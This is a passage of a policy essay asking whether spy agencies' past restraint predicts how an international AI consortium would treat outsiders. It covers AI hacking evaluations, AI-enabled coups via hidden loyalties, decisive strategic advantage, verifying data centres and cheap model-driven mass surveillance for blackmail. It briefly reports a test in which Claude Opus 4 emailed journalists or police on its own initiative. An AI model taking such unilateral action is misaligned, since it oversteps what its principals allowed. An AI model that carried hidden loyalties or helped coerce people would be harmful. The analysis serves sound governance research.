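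These cases suggest that Arden might gain little by threatening Belmar as a state but a good deal by threatening its trade minister. Information can also help its holder direct force it already has, as it did at Natanz and in Caracas. Information's coercive value is limited mainly when it is used alone against a government.

### People inside the agencies

The Israeli reservists are also an example of staff refusing to do the work. Secret programmes need employees, and any of them may refuse or talk. If each of 1,000 people had a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking in a given year (these numbers are invented too), the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 9.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a programme of 100 people. A leader who worries about leaks has a reason to drop the ugliest projects, or at least to keep them small.

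This restraint is limited because people usually leak after the decision, when it may be too late. The email Katharine Gun leaked reached the newspapers before the invasion of Iraq but did not prevent it. People who believe in their work can also be very discreet. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in early 1945, yet the public learned about Ultra only in the 1970s. One of its staff, John Cairncross, passed decrypts to the Soviet Union, but he was not trying to restrain anybody.

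The fall in the FBI's searches for Americans suggests that law and oversight restrain ordinary staff. They have less effect on leaders, who can often authorise what they want. After the scandals of the 1970s, the US Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and required presidents to approve covert actions and report them. Even so, the United States kept trying to replace foreign governments covertly. The new rules may have prevented other attempts, but nobody can count the operations that presidents dropped on legal advice.

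The case for the norm rests on leaders who gave something up because they thought it was wrong. In 1929 the new American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, learned that his department was funding a codebreaking office and cut off the money. He later explained that "gentlemen do not read each other's mail". But the army took over the work, and Stimson himself relied on decrypted Japanese messages after he became secretary of war in 1940. The norm restrained him while the stakes were low. A norm against coercing other states may be stronger than one against reading their mail. But it is hard to detect, because a government that holds back on principle leaves much the same record as one that holds back from caution.

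### Rivals who can answer

When two states can spy on each other, both have something to lose if either goes too far. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models this as a tacit threshold. A state tolerates foreign spying below the threshold and intervenes above it, so spies have a reason to moderate what they do. This is a plausible account of relations between Washington and Moscow, but a formal model shows only that such restraint makes sense, not that it explains what governments did.

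Reciprocity also cannot explain why the United States apparently did not blackmail Crypto AG's customers, since most of them could not read American messages in return. The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 would be a harder test, because any restraint in those years could not have come from fear of the same weapon.

### The nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan within a month. It was the only country with the bomb until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. If fear of retaliation in kind had been the main restraint, atomic threats or a war against the Soviet Union would have been most likely in these years.

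American leaders made surprisingly few threats while they alone had the atomic bomb. Truman expected the monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. His secretary of state, James Byrnes, hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more accommodating at a conference in London in September 1945, but he came home without an agreement. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum in 1946 over Soviet troops in Iran, though historians have found no such message. The closest the United States came to an atomic threat was in July 1948, after the Soviet Union had blockaded West Berlin. It sent about sixty B-29s, the type of bomber used at Hiroshima, to Britain, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted until the following May. Stalin had started it despite the American monopoly,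 which evidently gave Washington limited power to coerce him.

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes successive plans for fighting a war that would open with atomic attacks on Soviet industry. In private, some officers wanted to go much further and start a war before the Soviet Union could strike. In December 1947 a board reviewing the atomic tests at Bikini argued that the United States must be ready to attack before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked these passages for Truman's attention and did not try to discredit them. Truman did not adopt the policy, and wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

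The best-known public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, recommended one in an interview and lost his post. By then, as Time's *Background For War* pointed out, bombing Soviet factories would not have destroyed the bombs already made and hidden. Perishable access would have been a reason to strike earlier. The United States may have held off partly because American intelligence expected the monopoly to last several years longer than it did.

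The arsenal was also tiny at first. According to the Department of Energy (1993), the United States had two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The air force had asked for at least 123 about a month after Hiroshima. In early 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Arai finds in *U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* that military planners at the time thought it impractical to plan for nuclear use with so few weapons. The shortage is almost enough to explain why there was no preventive war through the end of 1947.

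A shortage of bombs does less to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1949. By then the arsenal was large enough to make an attack possible, with more than two bombs for each of the 70 Soviet cities considered in that year's Harmon Report, a military study of an atomic offensive. But an attack was still unattractive. The study estimated that it would destroy only 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and might strengthen the population's will to fight. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

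The size of the arsenal also explains the absence of war better than it explains the scarcity of threats, because few people knew how large it was. Senator Brien McMahon complained in 1949 that only a handful of officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Truman could have bluffed, but Moscow might not have believed him, since its spies in the bomb project had reported how fast the United States was producing bomb material.

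Truman's own reluctance mattered too. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) describes a meeting in July 1948, a few weeks into the Berlin blockade, at which the secretary of defence, James Forrestal, asked Truman to transfer the bombs from a civilian commission to the military. Truman answered that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He turned the request down two days later. A 1946 law had left that choice to him, so his reluctance carried weight even though the law forbade nothing. In September he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to order the bomb's use but would do so if necessary. Much of the evidence for his reluctance comes from the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who felt the same way and may have been glad to record it. Gentile also mentions a widespread ideal that America should never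 strike the first blow.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a state can hold back even when no rival has a matching weapon. But the Soviet army could have answered an American attack by attacking Western Europe, so the case doesn't tell us how a state acts when nobody can hurt it or its allies. Japan, which Truman did bomb, had no comparable way to retaliate by August 1945, although it and the United States were already fighting a total war.

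### The causes with the best support

The evidence is strongest for source protection as a restraint. Written rules and a documented cover story support it, and it fits the case of Crypto AG, where most of the other restraints were weak. No court represented the customers' interests, and few people who worked on the machines knew they were rigged. But making even one threat might have ended the CIA's access to every customer's messages.

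The next cause is that coercion offered a poor return. Washington may have had no demand that it could have enforced with a stolen cable, and in 1949 it had no plan of attack likely to bring victory with tolerable losses. Reciprocity probably plays a part wherever the target can retaliate, with spies or with tanks. The evidence for the remaining causes is weaker. Staff and overseers have exposed abuses more often than they have stopped leaders from ordering them, and the best example of the norm restraining a leader is a single president whose alternatives were unattractive anyway.

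Neither of the two leading causes of restraint depends on a government's good character, and neither stops it from using intelligence quietly. A government could protect its source, avoid threats that were not worth making, and still take advantage of a poorer neighbour in negotiations. Anyone who expects an AI club to show the same restraint has to explain what source the club would lose by making a threat, or why carrying out the threat would harm the club.

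## Which features of transformative AI break the comparison?

The best-supported reasons why intelligence powers held back are that they feared losing a source and that coercion gained them little. Transformative AI could weaken both. It could also replace the employees who might refuse or leak, and put its holder so far ahead that no rival could respond. Where AI removes a restraint, the surveillance record is too reassuring, because the restraint it shows would not carry over to an AI club. But a club would also depend on enormous buildings and on chips that several countries help to make, and it might have a public treaty and benefits to share, so the record could also be too alarming.

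### Breaking in for $168

An intercepted cable provides only information, which people must then act on. AI systems can also take some actions themselves, and researchers have measured this ability best in hacking.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished in six of ten attempts and was the first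 to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. By the summer, two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed all 32 steps, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

The Last Ones was an easy target because nobody was defending it, AISI gave the models access to the network, and they faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted weakness. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten it in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.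 GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Even this result has large caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no security team to respond. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login credentials. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

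A test on real systems supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI.

For a state that already employs good hackers, AI mainly changes the price of an attack. At Zero Energy's median cost, a thousand successful attacks on similar networks would take about $168,000 of computing. The intruder would then have the same choice Arden had in Belmar's port, to copy the files or stop the cranes.

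But easier break-ins do not by themselves make governments give in. State hacking has rarely won concessions, so even a hundred times as many intrusions might win very few more. Defenders can also use AI. A commentary from RUSI, a defence think tank in London, suggests that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills or insiders. But an AI club would deny outsiders comparable tools, at least for a while.

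Hacking is also only a small part of what transformative AI could do. A club might design weapons that Belmar could not resist, or medicines that it could not do without. Stolen information has limited power to coerce, but such weapons or medicines could have much more, so the surveillance record would be too reassuring. Arms races and trade embargoes would be better precedents.

### When exposure costs less

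In the earlier example, Arden kept quiet because using a secret would have brought a benefit (B) of 10 but an expected loss of 15. The expected loss is p × V = 0.3 × 50, where p is the chance of exposing the source and V is the value of keeping it.

Much of V came from how hard a source is to replace. If Belmar changed its ciphers, Arden might wait years for another way in. If an AI model could find one within days, losing the first would matter much less. If V falls to 5, the expected loss is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and Arden acts.

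The effect is even larger for open threats, where p is close to 1. Blackmail used to make sense for Arden only if it brought in more than about 50. Now it needs to bring in only 5, so a demand worth 10 makes sense when it would have been foolish before. American restraint towards Crypto AG's customers depended heavily on a high V.

How low V is depends on how easily a model can replace what its holder loses. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, reports that Mythos has already found thousands of serious software flaws, so losing one need not end the capability. The two Astra models also found routes into Zero Energy that its builders had not planted.

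However, a flaw loses its value once someone fixes it. If Arden uses a flaw against Belmar and Belmar's engineers find out, the software's maker can fix it in every country, and Arden then can't use it against other targets either. Britain's cyber agency now tells organisations to install fixes within hours rather than days, and defenders can use AI to look for flaws before attackers find them. If the supply of new flaws ran down, V would rise again. AISI's test can't show how quickly that might happen, because Zero Energy ran on a fixed set of updates from before September 2026.

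Faster fixing protects Belmar, but it doesn't necessarily make Arden more patient. In Axelrod and Iliev's version of the formula, the value of waiting depends on the difference between persistence, the chance that access survives if left unused, and stealth, the chance that it survives if used. Suppose V is again 50 and the discount for the future is their 0.9. If persistence is 0.9 and stealth is 0.3, waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.3) × 50 = 27, so Arden saves its access. If rapid fixing cuts persistence to 0.4 and stealth to 0.2, waiting is worth only 9, so Arden uses its access now.

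Both versions of the formula include only the loss of the source. A club caught making threats might also lose members, customers or suppliers, and those losses could be larger for a club than for a spy agency. But these are different restraints from the one that protected Crypto AG's customers, so a defender needs evidence from outside codebreaking to show that they would be strong enough.

### Fewer people to say no

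In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev from power. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a leader with AI that could do the jobs of soldiers, officials and technicians would no longer need their cooperation to seize power. People who seize power have always needed that cooperation, and some of those they depend on may refuse. The paper describes three dangers. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them rather than the law. Someone involved in training a system could give it a hidden loyalty that would take effect after an army or ministry had started to rely on it. A few people could also keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves, leaving everyone who might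 oppose them with weaker ones.

The argument is about takeovers at home, but a government that wants to misuse AI abroad also needs people to carry out its orders. The 2003 plan to eavesdrop on the Security Council had to be shared with staff such as Katharine Gun, who leaked it. At the leak rate invented earlier, a 1 in 10,000 chance per employee per year, a programme of 1,000 people has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak over ten years. If AI did most of the work and only ten people knew, the chance would be about 1 per cent.

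Leaks seldom stopped leaders, but they let everyone else find out what had happened. Gun, Snowden and Witness K were all insiders, and without people like them the public record of surveillance would look far cleaner. An AI club with a tiny staff would have fewer people who could leak, so it could behave exactly as the surveillance agencies did and still have a much cleaner public record.

One good reply, from a comment on the online version of *AI-enabled coups*, is that a leader who seized power this way would have to trust the AI and could no longer easily use people to control it. That is a strong reason not to try, but it restrains only leaders who believe it. Another good reply is that developers can train models to refuse. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 sometimes went further and emailed journalists or the police when it came across serious wrongdoing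 and its instructions told it to take initiative. But a government with full control of a model could presumably train that behaviour out, which would be harder to do with a human translator.

AI staff might also reduce the pettier kinds of abuse. They would have no personal reason to look up a former wife, as a human officer might, and much of the FBI's misuse of Section 702 came from careless searches that better controls largely stopped. The surveillance record therefore probably overstates the risk that officers will break internal rules and understates the risk that leaders will order coercion.

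In a club of states, reluctant members could act as a check in place of reluctant employees. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Its computing would be split equally between the United States and the other founding members. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and each member would hold only part of the encrypted model. The plan's author admits that the United States might not accept the switches. They would at least give someone other than the leading state a way to refuse, which a Chilean delegate in 2003 did not have.

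### A lead that feeds itself

Reciprocity restrains a state only if others can hurt it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. AI might produce such a lead because it can do AI research. A state with slightly better systems could use them to build much better ones, and its lead would grow while rivals were still catching up.

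Whether AI's improvement of its own software speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and its research speed is proportional to the quality of its software. Suppose also that each doubling of the total research done so far doubles that quality r times. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next two take about 4.2 and three months. If r is 0.5, they take 12 and 24 months. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months.

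The pace of AI progress also determines how much a lead matters. Suppose Arden is six months ahead. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, Arden's systems can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival's. If it doubles every month, they can handle tasks 64 times as long. A rival that could tolerate a six-month gap at the slower rate might be unable to compete at the faster one.

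There is evidence that progress has accelerated. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat that trend. But a faster trend could also come from more chips, more money or more researchers. AISI relied on only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and said it was unclear whether the latest jump would last. It also found that results on general software tasks from the research non-profit METR implied a steady doubling time of about four months since late 2024, which doesn't look like a runaway process.

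The more direct evidence comes largely from AI companies. Scher and colleagues note that some companies claim AI writes a substantial part of their code, but more code does not necessarily mean faster research. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. The tools made them 19 per cent slower, though they believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Models have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is probably out of date. But the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a good reason to be careful with companies' reports about themselves.

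Some people who take the feedback loop seriously have grown more doubtful about its size. One of them, who wrote Forethought's plan, now puts more weight on a relatively muted acceleration from software alone. Rivals also keep catching up. Models that anyone can download trail the best private ones by four to seven months on hacking, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A decisive advantage is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely. If anyone gained one, even great powers would be in the position of Crypto AG's customers, and the mutual restraint between Washington and Moscow would be no guide.

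For most countries, the change would be smaller than it sounds. Belmar, for example, could not retaliate against a superpower before AI either, so it has no reciprocity to lose. But it could lose the protection of being able to play rival powers off against each other.

### Would rivals wait?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), think rivals would act before anyone gained a decisive advantage. A state that built vastly superhuman AI would threaten the others whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would have every reason to stop the project early. They could start with spying and cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. Knowing this, the leader would hold back. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes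 relations between the leading AI powers.

If they are right, reciprocity survives in another form, and an AI club could not count on using its lead freely. AI hacking makes the argument somewhat stronger, because the same tools that make it easy to attack Belmar could make it easy to attack a data centre.

Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect comparison for threats to sabotage a rival's AI project. Nuclear retaliation answers an attack that nobody could miss, but sabotage has to come before the danger has fully arrived, and the state threatening it may not know when that is. A software breakthrough might involve no new construction or unusual power use. If the state waits for certainty, it may act too late, but if it acts on a rumour, it may start a war with a nuclear power over an ordinary training run.

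The historical cases of sabotage also involved weaker targets. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq began enriching uranium in secret. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. When the United States was building the first atomic bomb, the Soviet Union stole the designs but did not sabotage the factories. These cases suggest that sabotage delays a determined government more often than it stops one, and that states are reluctant to sabotage countries that can retaliate.

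Even successful deterrence would mostly protect the states capable of sabotage. The United States could be too frightened of China to seek world domination and still bully Belmar. The means of restraint would also be far more dangerous than those states use against spies. States usually responded to a spying scandal by expelling some diplomats. If they respond to a large AI lead by attacking the leading state's territory, the surveillance record understates the risk of war, even if it is about right on the risk of domination.

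### What a satellite can see

The size of frontier AI development is the most concrete feature that should make a club safer. Development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues propose to find them through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers as well as national intelligence. The largest data centres use as much power as a city, and independent researchers can estimate their capacity from satellite pictures of their cooling equipment.

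A club would find it hard to hide that it was building frontier AI on a large scale, whereas the victims of the Crypto AG operation did not know that anyone had the capability. Outsiders would therefore at least have time to object, bargain or build something of their own.

People can see a building without knowing what happens inside. In 2012, a year before Snowden's leaks, the magazine Wired described the enormous data centre that the NSA was building in Bluffdale, Utah. Anyone could look at the construction site, but the German chancellor could not have learned from it whether her phone was tapped. Using a finished model also takes far less computing than training one, and no satellite could pick out a $168 attack from the rest of a data centre's work. Scher and colleagues want to ban unmonitored clusters of more than 16 leading chips. Sixteen such chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025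 and could fit in an ordinary office.

The surveillance record therefore overstates the risk of secret possession of a capability, but it remains a fair warning about secret use. Outsiders who can see a data centre know where to inspect, but they would need inspectors or reliable technical monitoring inside it to learn much about use.

### Chips from somewhere else

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. American companies design most of them, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Forethought lists ways such countries could pressure the United States if it tried to build AGI alone. They could withhold chips or machines, threaten to supply China, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects.

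Spy agencies seldom depended on other governments as heavily as an AI club would for chips and chipmaking machines, so the threat of an embargo could restrain the club in a way that the surveillance record doesn't show. An embargo would work slowly, because installed chips would keep running and the next generation of systems would suffer more than the present one. Club members could also put pressure on supplier countries. Washington has persuaded the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China, with leverage that came partly from the American technology in ASML's machines.

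Partners may also lose their leverage once the work is done. British scientists helped build the atomic bomb, but the 1946 American law that put the weapon under civilian control also cut Britain off from further nuclear information.

The most important difference is that the countries that supply the chip industry hold the leverage. In Forethought's plan the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would be founding members, so they would use their influence from inside the club, perhaps to get a better share of the profits. Belmar makes no chips, and under the draft treaty only members would have a right to buy advanced ones, so outsiders would depend on the club more than it depended on them. The surveillance record is therefore somewhat too alarming a guide for suppliers, but the club could add chips to the things it threatens to withhold from everyone else.

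### Something to share, and to withhold

A stolen secret loses value when its holder shares it, but a club could sell AI services such as medical research or software to the whole world and still have as much of both. The club would have a commercial reason to treat outsiders well, because customers who expect blackmail look for another supplier.

Forethought's draft treaty reserves 10 per cent of the project's equity for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. The equal half would give each of 185 countries roughly 0.03 per cent of the profits, which could still be a lot of money if AI transformed the world economy. Outsiders in good standing could also buy access to some of the models.

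Countries that lost their good standing would lose all of this and be barred from any AI-related trade. The founding members would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed to decide who was in good standing. If they agreed, they could cut off Belmar without any other member's vote.

The old agencies rarely had this form of coercion. With no secret source to lose, the club could carry out the threat, restore the service when Belmar gave in, and repeat the threat the following year. Sharing therefore gives the club a reason to be generous and a convenient way to be harsh. Which matters more depends on whether Belmar can get the same service elsewhere. If it can, the surveillance record may overstate the danger, but if its hospitals and tax office run on the club's models and no substitute exists, the record greatly understates it.

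### A purpose in writing

President Truman created the NSA in 1952 with a secret memorandum, and the agreement behind the Five Eyes stayed secret for more than sixty years. Foreigners had no text to cite when they objected to what these agencies did. An AI club with a public charter would give them one. Forethought's draft states that the project exists to build safe, secure and beneficial AGI, and it defines each of those terms. It also includes a promise to outsiders that members will not use AI to violate any country's sovereignty.

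That partly answers the guest-list objection, because the club would owe Belmar something. It would also remove one excuse for the conduct in the surveillance record, which was that no rule mentioned spying. But the draft does not specify whether copying data from a foreign network violates sovereignty, which lawyers have disagreed about for years. The promise also covers only countries in good standing, so a club that wanted to coerce Belmar could first vote to change Belmar's standing and then act without breaking the promise.

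## Which features of transformative AI preserve the comparison?

Even if the club left Belmar in good standing and kept its promise on paper, Belmar could not easily find out whether members were using AI to read its government's letters, just as most countries could not easily find out whether the NSA was spying on them. Hidden use matters to the critic's causal claim, C4, because the agencies that broke rules on spying mostly did so where few people could notice. AI also resembles surveillance in how easily a defensive tool becomes an offensive one, in who gets to use it early, and in whom the law protects.

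### What an inspector could learn

Researchers have worked out in some detail how one state might check another's data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests measuring power use, because its pattern may show whether the chips are developing a model or running a finished one. Suppliers' documents, news reports and social media posts could reveal undeclared sites. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies the design of nuclear plants.

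*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a finer test. Running a particular model on a particular number of chips might produce a recognisable pattern of activity, or signature. An operator could then show that its chips matched the signature of a permitted task, such as running the open model Llama 3 on 128 chips. It is unclear how well signatures could distinguish very similar tasks.

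These methods would show where the chips are and roughly what kind of computing they do, which is most of what a treaty limiting training runs needs. Belmar also needs to know what text a model is processing. A model would use the same chips and about the same power to summarise hospital records as to summarise Belmar's diplomatic cables, so an inspector would have to see the text to tell the difference. *Mechanisms to Verify* proposes that inspectors might examine the code while a model processes harmless data, but not while it processes sensitive data, such as material on national security. This compromise is sensible, since no government would let foreigners read its secrets to prove that it was obeying a treaty, but it exempts the use that Belmar is worried about.

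The company that made the model may not see that use either. American intelligence agencies run classified AI on networks designed never to connect to the public internet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). In a lawsuit, the ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties group, notes that even the NSA had basic gaps in how it tracked its own AI capabilities, as two inspectors general found. The NSA may since have closed those gaps, but it has not published the studies and plans that followed.

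A defender could reply that AI might be easier to audit than people. An analyst who skims a letter leaves no record of what she noticed, while a computer can log every question someone puts to a model and every answer it gives. Defense One (2020) reported that the NSA was already using AI to help staff follow its collection rules. A club that wanted to prove its good conduct could therefore keep better records than the old agencies did. But Belmar could not read those records, so they would help outsiders only if the club let someone independent examine them.

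### Breaking in to protect yourself

A state that arms to protect itself can frighten its neighbours, who arm in turn because they can't be sure of its motives. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a 2017 book by the political scientist Ben Buchanan, applies the idea to hacking.

Buchanan starts from the fact that a targeted cyberattack takes long preparation inside the target's network. A government can build a missile at home, but it usually has to enter a network, study it and adapt its code to it before it can do precise damage there. So even a government that only wants the option of attacking later has a reason to break in early. Governments also break in for defence, because reading foreign hackers' computers is a good way to learn what they are planning. Whatever the motive, the intruder gains access it could use to do harm.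 The victim has to guess the intruder's motive, and a wrong guess could start a conflict that neither side wanted.

The NSA carried out a defensive break-in of this kind against a Chinese hacking group it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. As Buchanan recounts from a document Snowden leaked, the agency's network defenders asked its hackers for help. The hackers got into five computers the group used to launch its operations. They found the group's new tools and information about its future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials, and the defenders used the findings to protect American networks. But a Chinese technician who discovered the intrusion would have seen American hackers inside Chinese computers, with no sign of their purpose. Buchanan notes that wiping computers at Sony and the Saudi oil company Aramco took no more access than a defensive break-in does.

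AI makes the two purposes even harder to separate, because finding a flaw in software comes before the decision about what to do with it. Suppose Arden's model finds a flaw in the program that runs Belmar's cranes. Arden can tell the manufacturer, which will fix it, or keep quiet and use it to get in. The model's work is the same in both cases. In 2020, Defense One reported that the NSA was using AI to look for signs of coming attacks in web traffic, and that the agency's director, General Paul Nakasone, wanted AI to find weaknesses in systems it might need to enter. The agency has reportedly tried Anthropic's Mythos for both defence and attack.

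Arden could therefore truthfully say that it needed its best models for protection, but Belmar would learn very little from this. Belmar could count the flaws that Arden reported to manufacturers, but not the ones it kept secret.

Jon Lindsay, reviewing Buchanan's book in Nye, Kollars and colleagues' *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), accepts that spying and sabotage are hard to tell apart but doubts that the confusion leads to war. States hit by spying campaigns or disruptive attacks have mostly done nothing, imposed sanctions or replied in secret. In war games with American officials and military personnel, players avoided hacking early in a crisis because it seemed too provocative, and later because ordinary weapons seemed more effective. Lindsay also points out that a failed attack can expose the method behind it, so a state that can read its rival's messages usually has a good reason to keep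 reading them rather than attack.

This is a strong objection to the fear of escalation, and it supports the defender's view that most spying goes no further than spying. But the last part depends on access being hard to replace, which AI may change. The lack of retaliation is also less reassuring when the victim, like Belmar, has nothing to retaliate with.

Another reviewer, Rebecca Slayton, argues that attackers have no general advantage in cyberspace and that the balance depends on who attacks whom. This is a reason to be wary of saying that AI favours attack. In the case of an AI club, however, the attacker is a member with the best models and the defender is an outsider without them, which puts the defender at a disadvantage.

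### The agencies are already customers

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference in late August 2026, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies involved or say whether any of them had given the agency an unreleased system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* explains that "access" could mean using a company's own service, installing a model on government computers, or obtaining one to test the security of classified networks.

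An executive order in June had also given the NSA's director the job of deciding which models are good enough at hacking to need extra scrutiny. Under the order's voluntary scheme, developers can let the government use such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The officials who judge how dangerous a model is would thus work for an agency with an obvious use for it. The choice of agency is understandable, since few others have the expertise, but it gives an intelligence service the capability from the start.

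In September, David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said he expected AI to help analysts sift the agency's huge stores of data and do "much faster" what now takes them days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). "Volume has always been a problem," he said (ExecutiveBiz, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). The CIA plans to use similar "AI coworkers" to spot trends and help analysts draft their judgments. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the analysts would still do the thinking.

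Officials who speak at industry conferences have reasons to sound ambitious, and the agencies have had trouble getting computing equipment. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in May a shortage of advanced chips was keeping the CIA and the NSA from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT. The White House had approved a $9 billion request for more computing, but Congress still had to agree. Even with the money, the agencies would have to wait for new classified data centres.

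The plans still matter to the choice of reference class. A defender who calls an AI club a new kind of institution has to account for its earliest users, some of which would be existing institutions. The NSA would keep its targets, its legal powers and many of its staff. Kosiba promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law, so how much his promise protects Belmar depends on what that law requires.

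### Ten million messages

Intelligence agencies have long collected more than their staff could read. Suppose Arden has stored 10 million intercepted messages from Belmar, and an analyst can read 500 a day, or about one a minute. Reading them all would take one analyst 20,000 working days, or about 91 years at 220 working days a year. At $400 a day, this would cost Arden $8 million.

AI companies charge by the token, which averages about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic released its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at a list price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written. Assume the average message is 300 tokens long, Arden sends 200 tokens of instructions with each one, and the model replies in 20 tokens, enough for a score and a few words of explanation.

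Reading: 10 million × 500 tokens = 5 billion tokens, or $5,000

Writing: 10 million × 20 tokens = 200 million tokens, or $1,000

Reading the whole store would cost $6,000. With a model priced five times as high, it would cost $30,000, still a tiny fraction of what the analysts would cost.

The $6,000 does not cover collecting the messages, transcribing phone calls or building a secure data centre, and a spy agency can't simply send its secrets to a public service at the public price. The figure also depends on the model making no mistakes.

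Suppose that 1,000 of the messages matter. The model finds 900 of them, but it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, which is almost 100,000 messages, so fewer than one flagged message in a hundred would be important. Checking every flagged message would not recover the 100 important ones the model missed, and it would take an analyst about 202 days and cost roughly $81,000, more than 13 times as much as running the model.

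Even so, the yield is far higher. In the same 202 days, an analyst who picked messages at random would expect to find about ten important ones, compared with 900. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because analysts already search by name, telephone number or keyword, which computers have made easy for decades. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* identifies the real change, which is that a language model can search by meaning. If someone asks who is organising a protest, a model can pick out a person whose messages never contain the word "protest".

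The worrying feature for the surveillance record is that Arden can search the same store for anything it likes. Finding an official with gambling debts would take about as much effort as finding a hidden weapons programme. Most stolen secrets can't force a government to do anything, but individuals are easier to pressure, and until now someone had to spend days looking for their weak points. The shortage of readers protected people who seemed too unimportant to read about. If that protection goes, Arden could gain more blackmail material and better-informed negotiators without intercepting any more messages.

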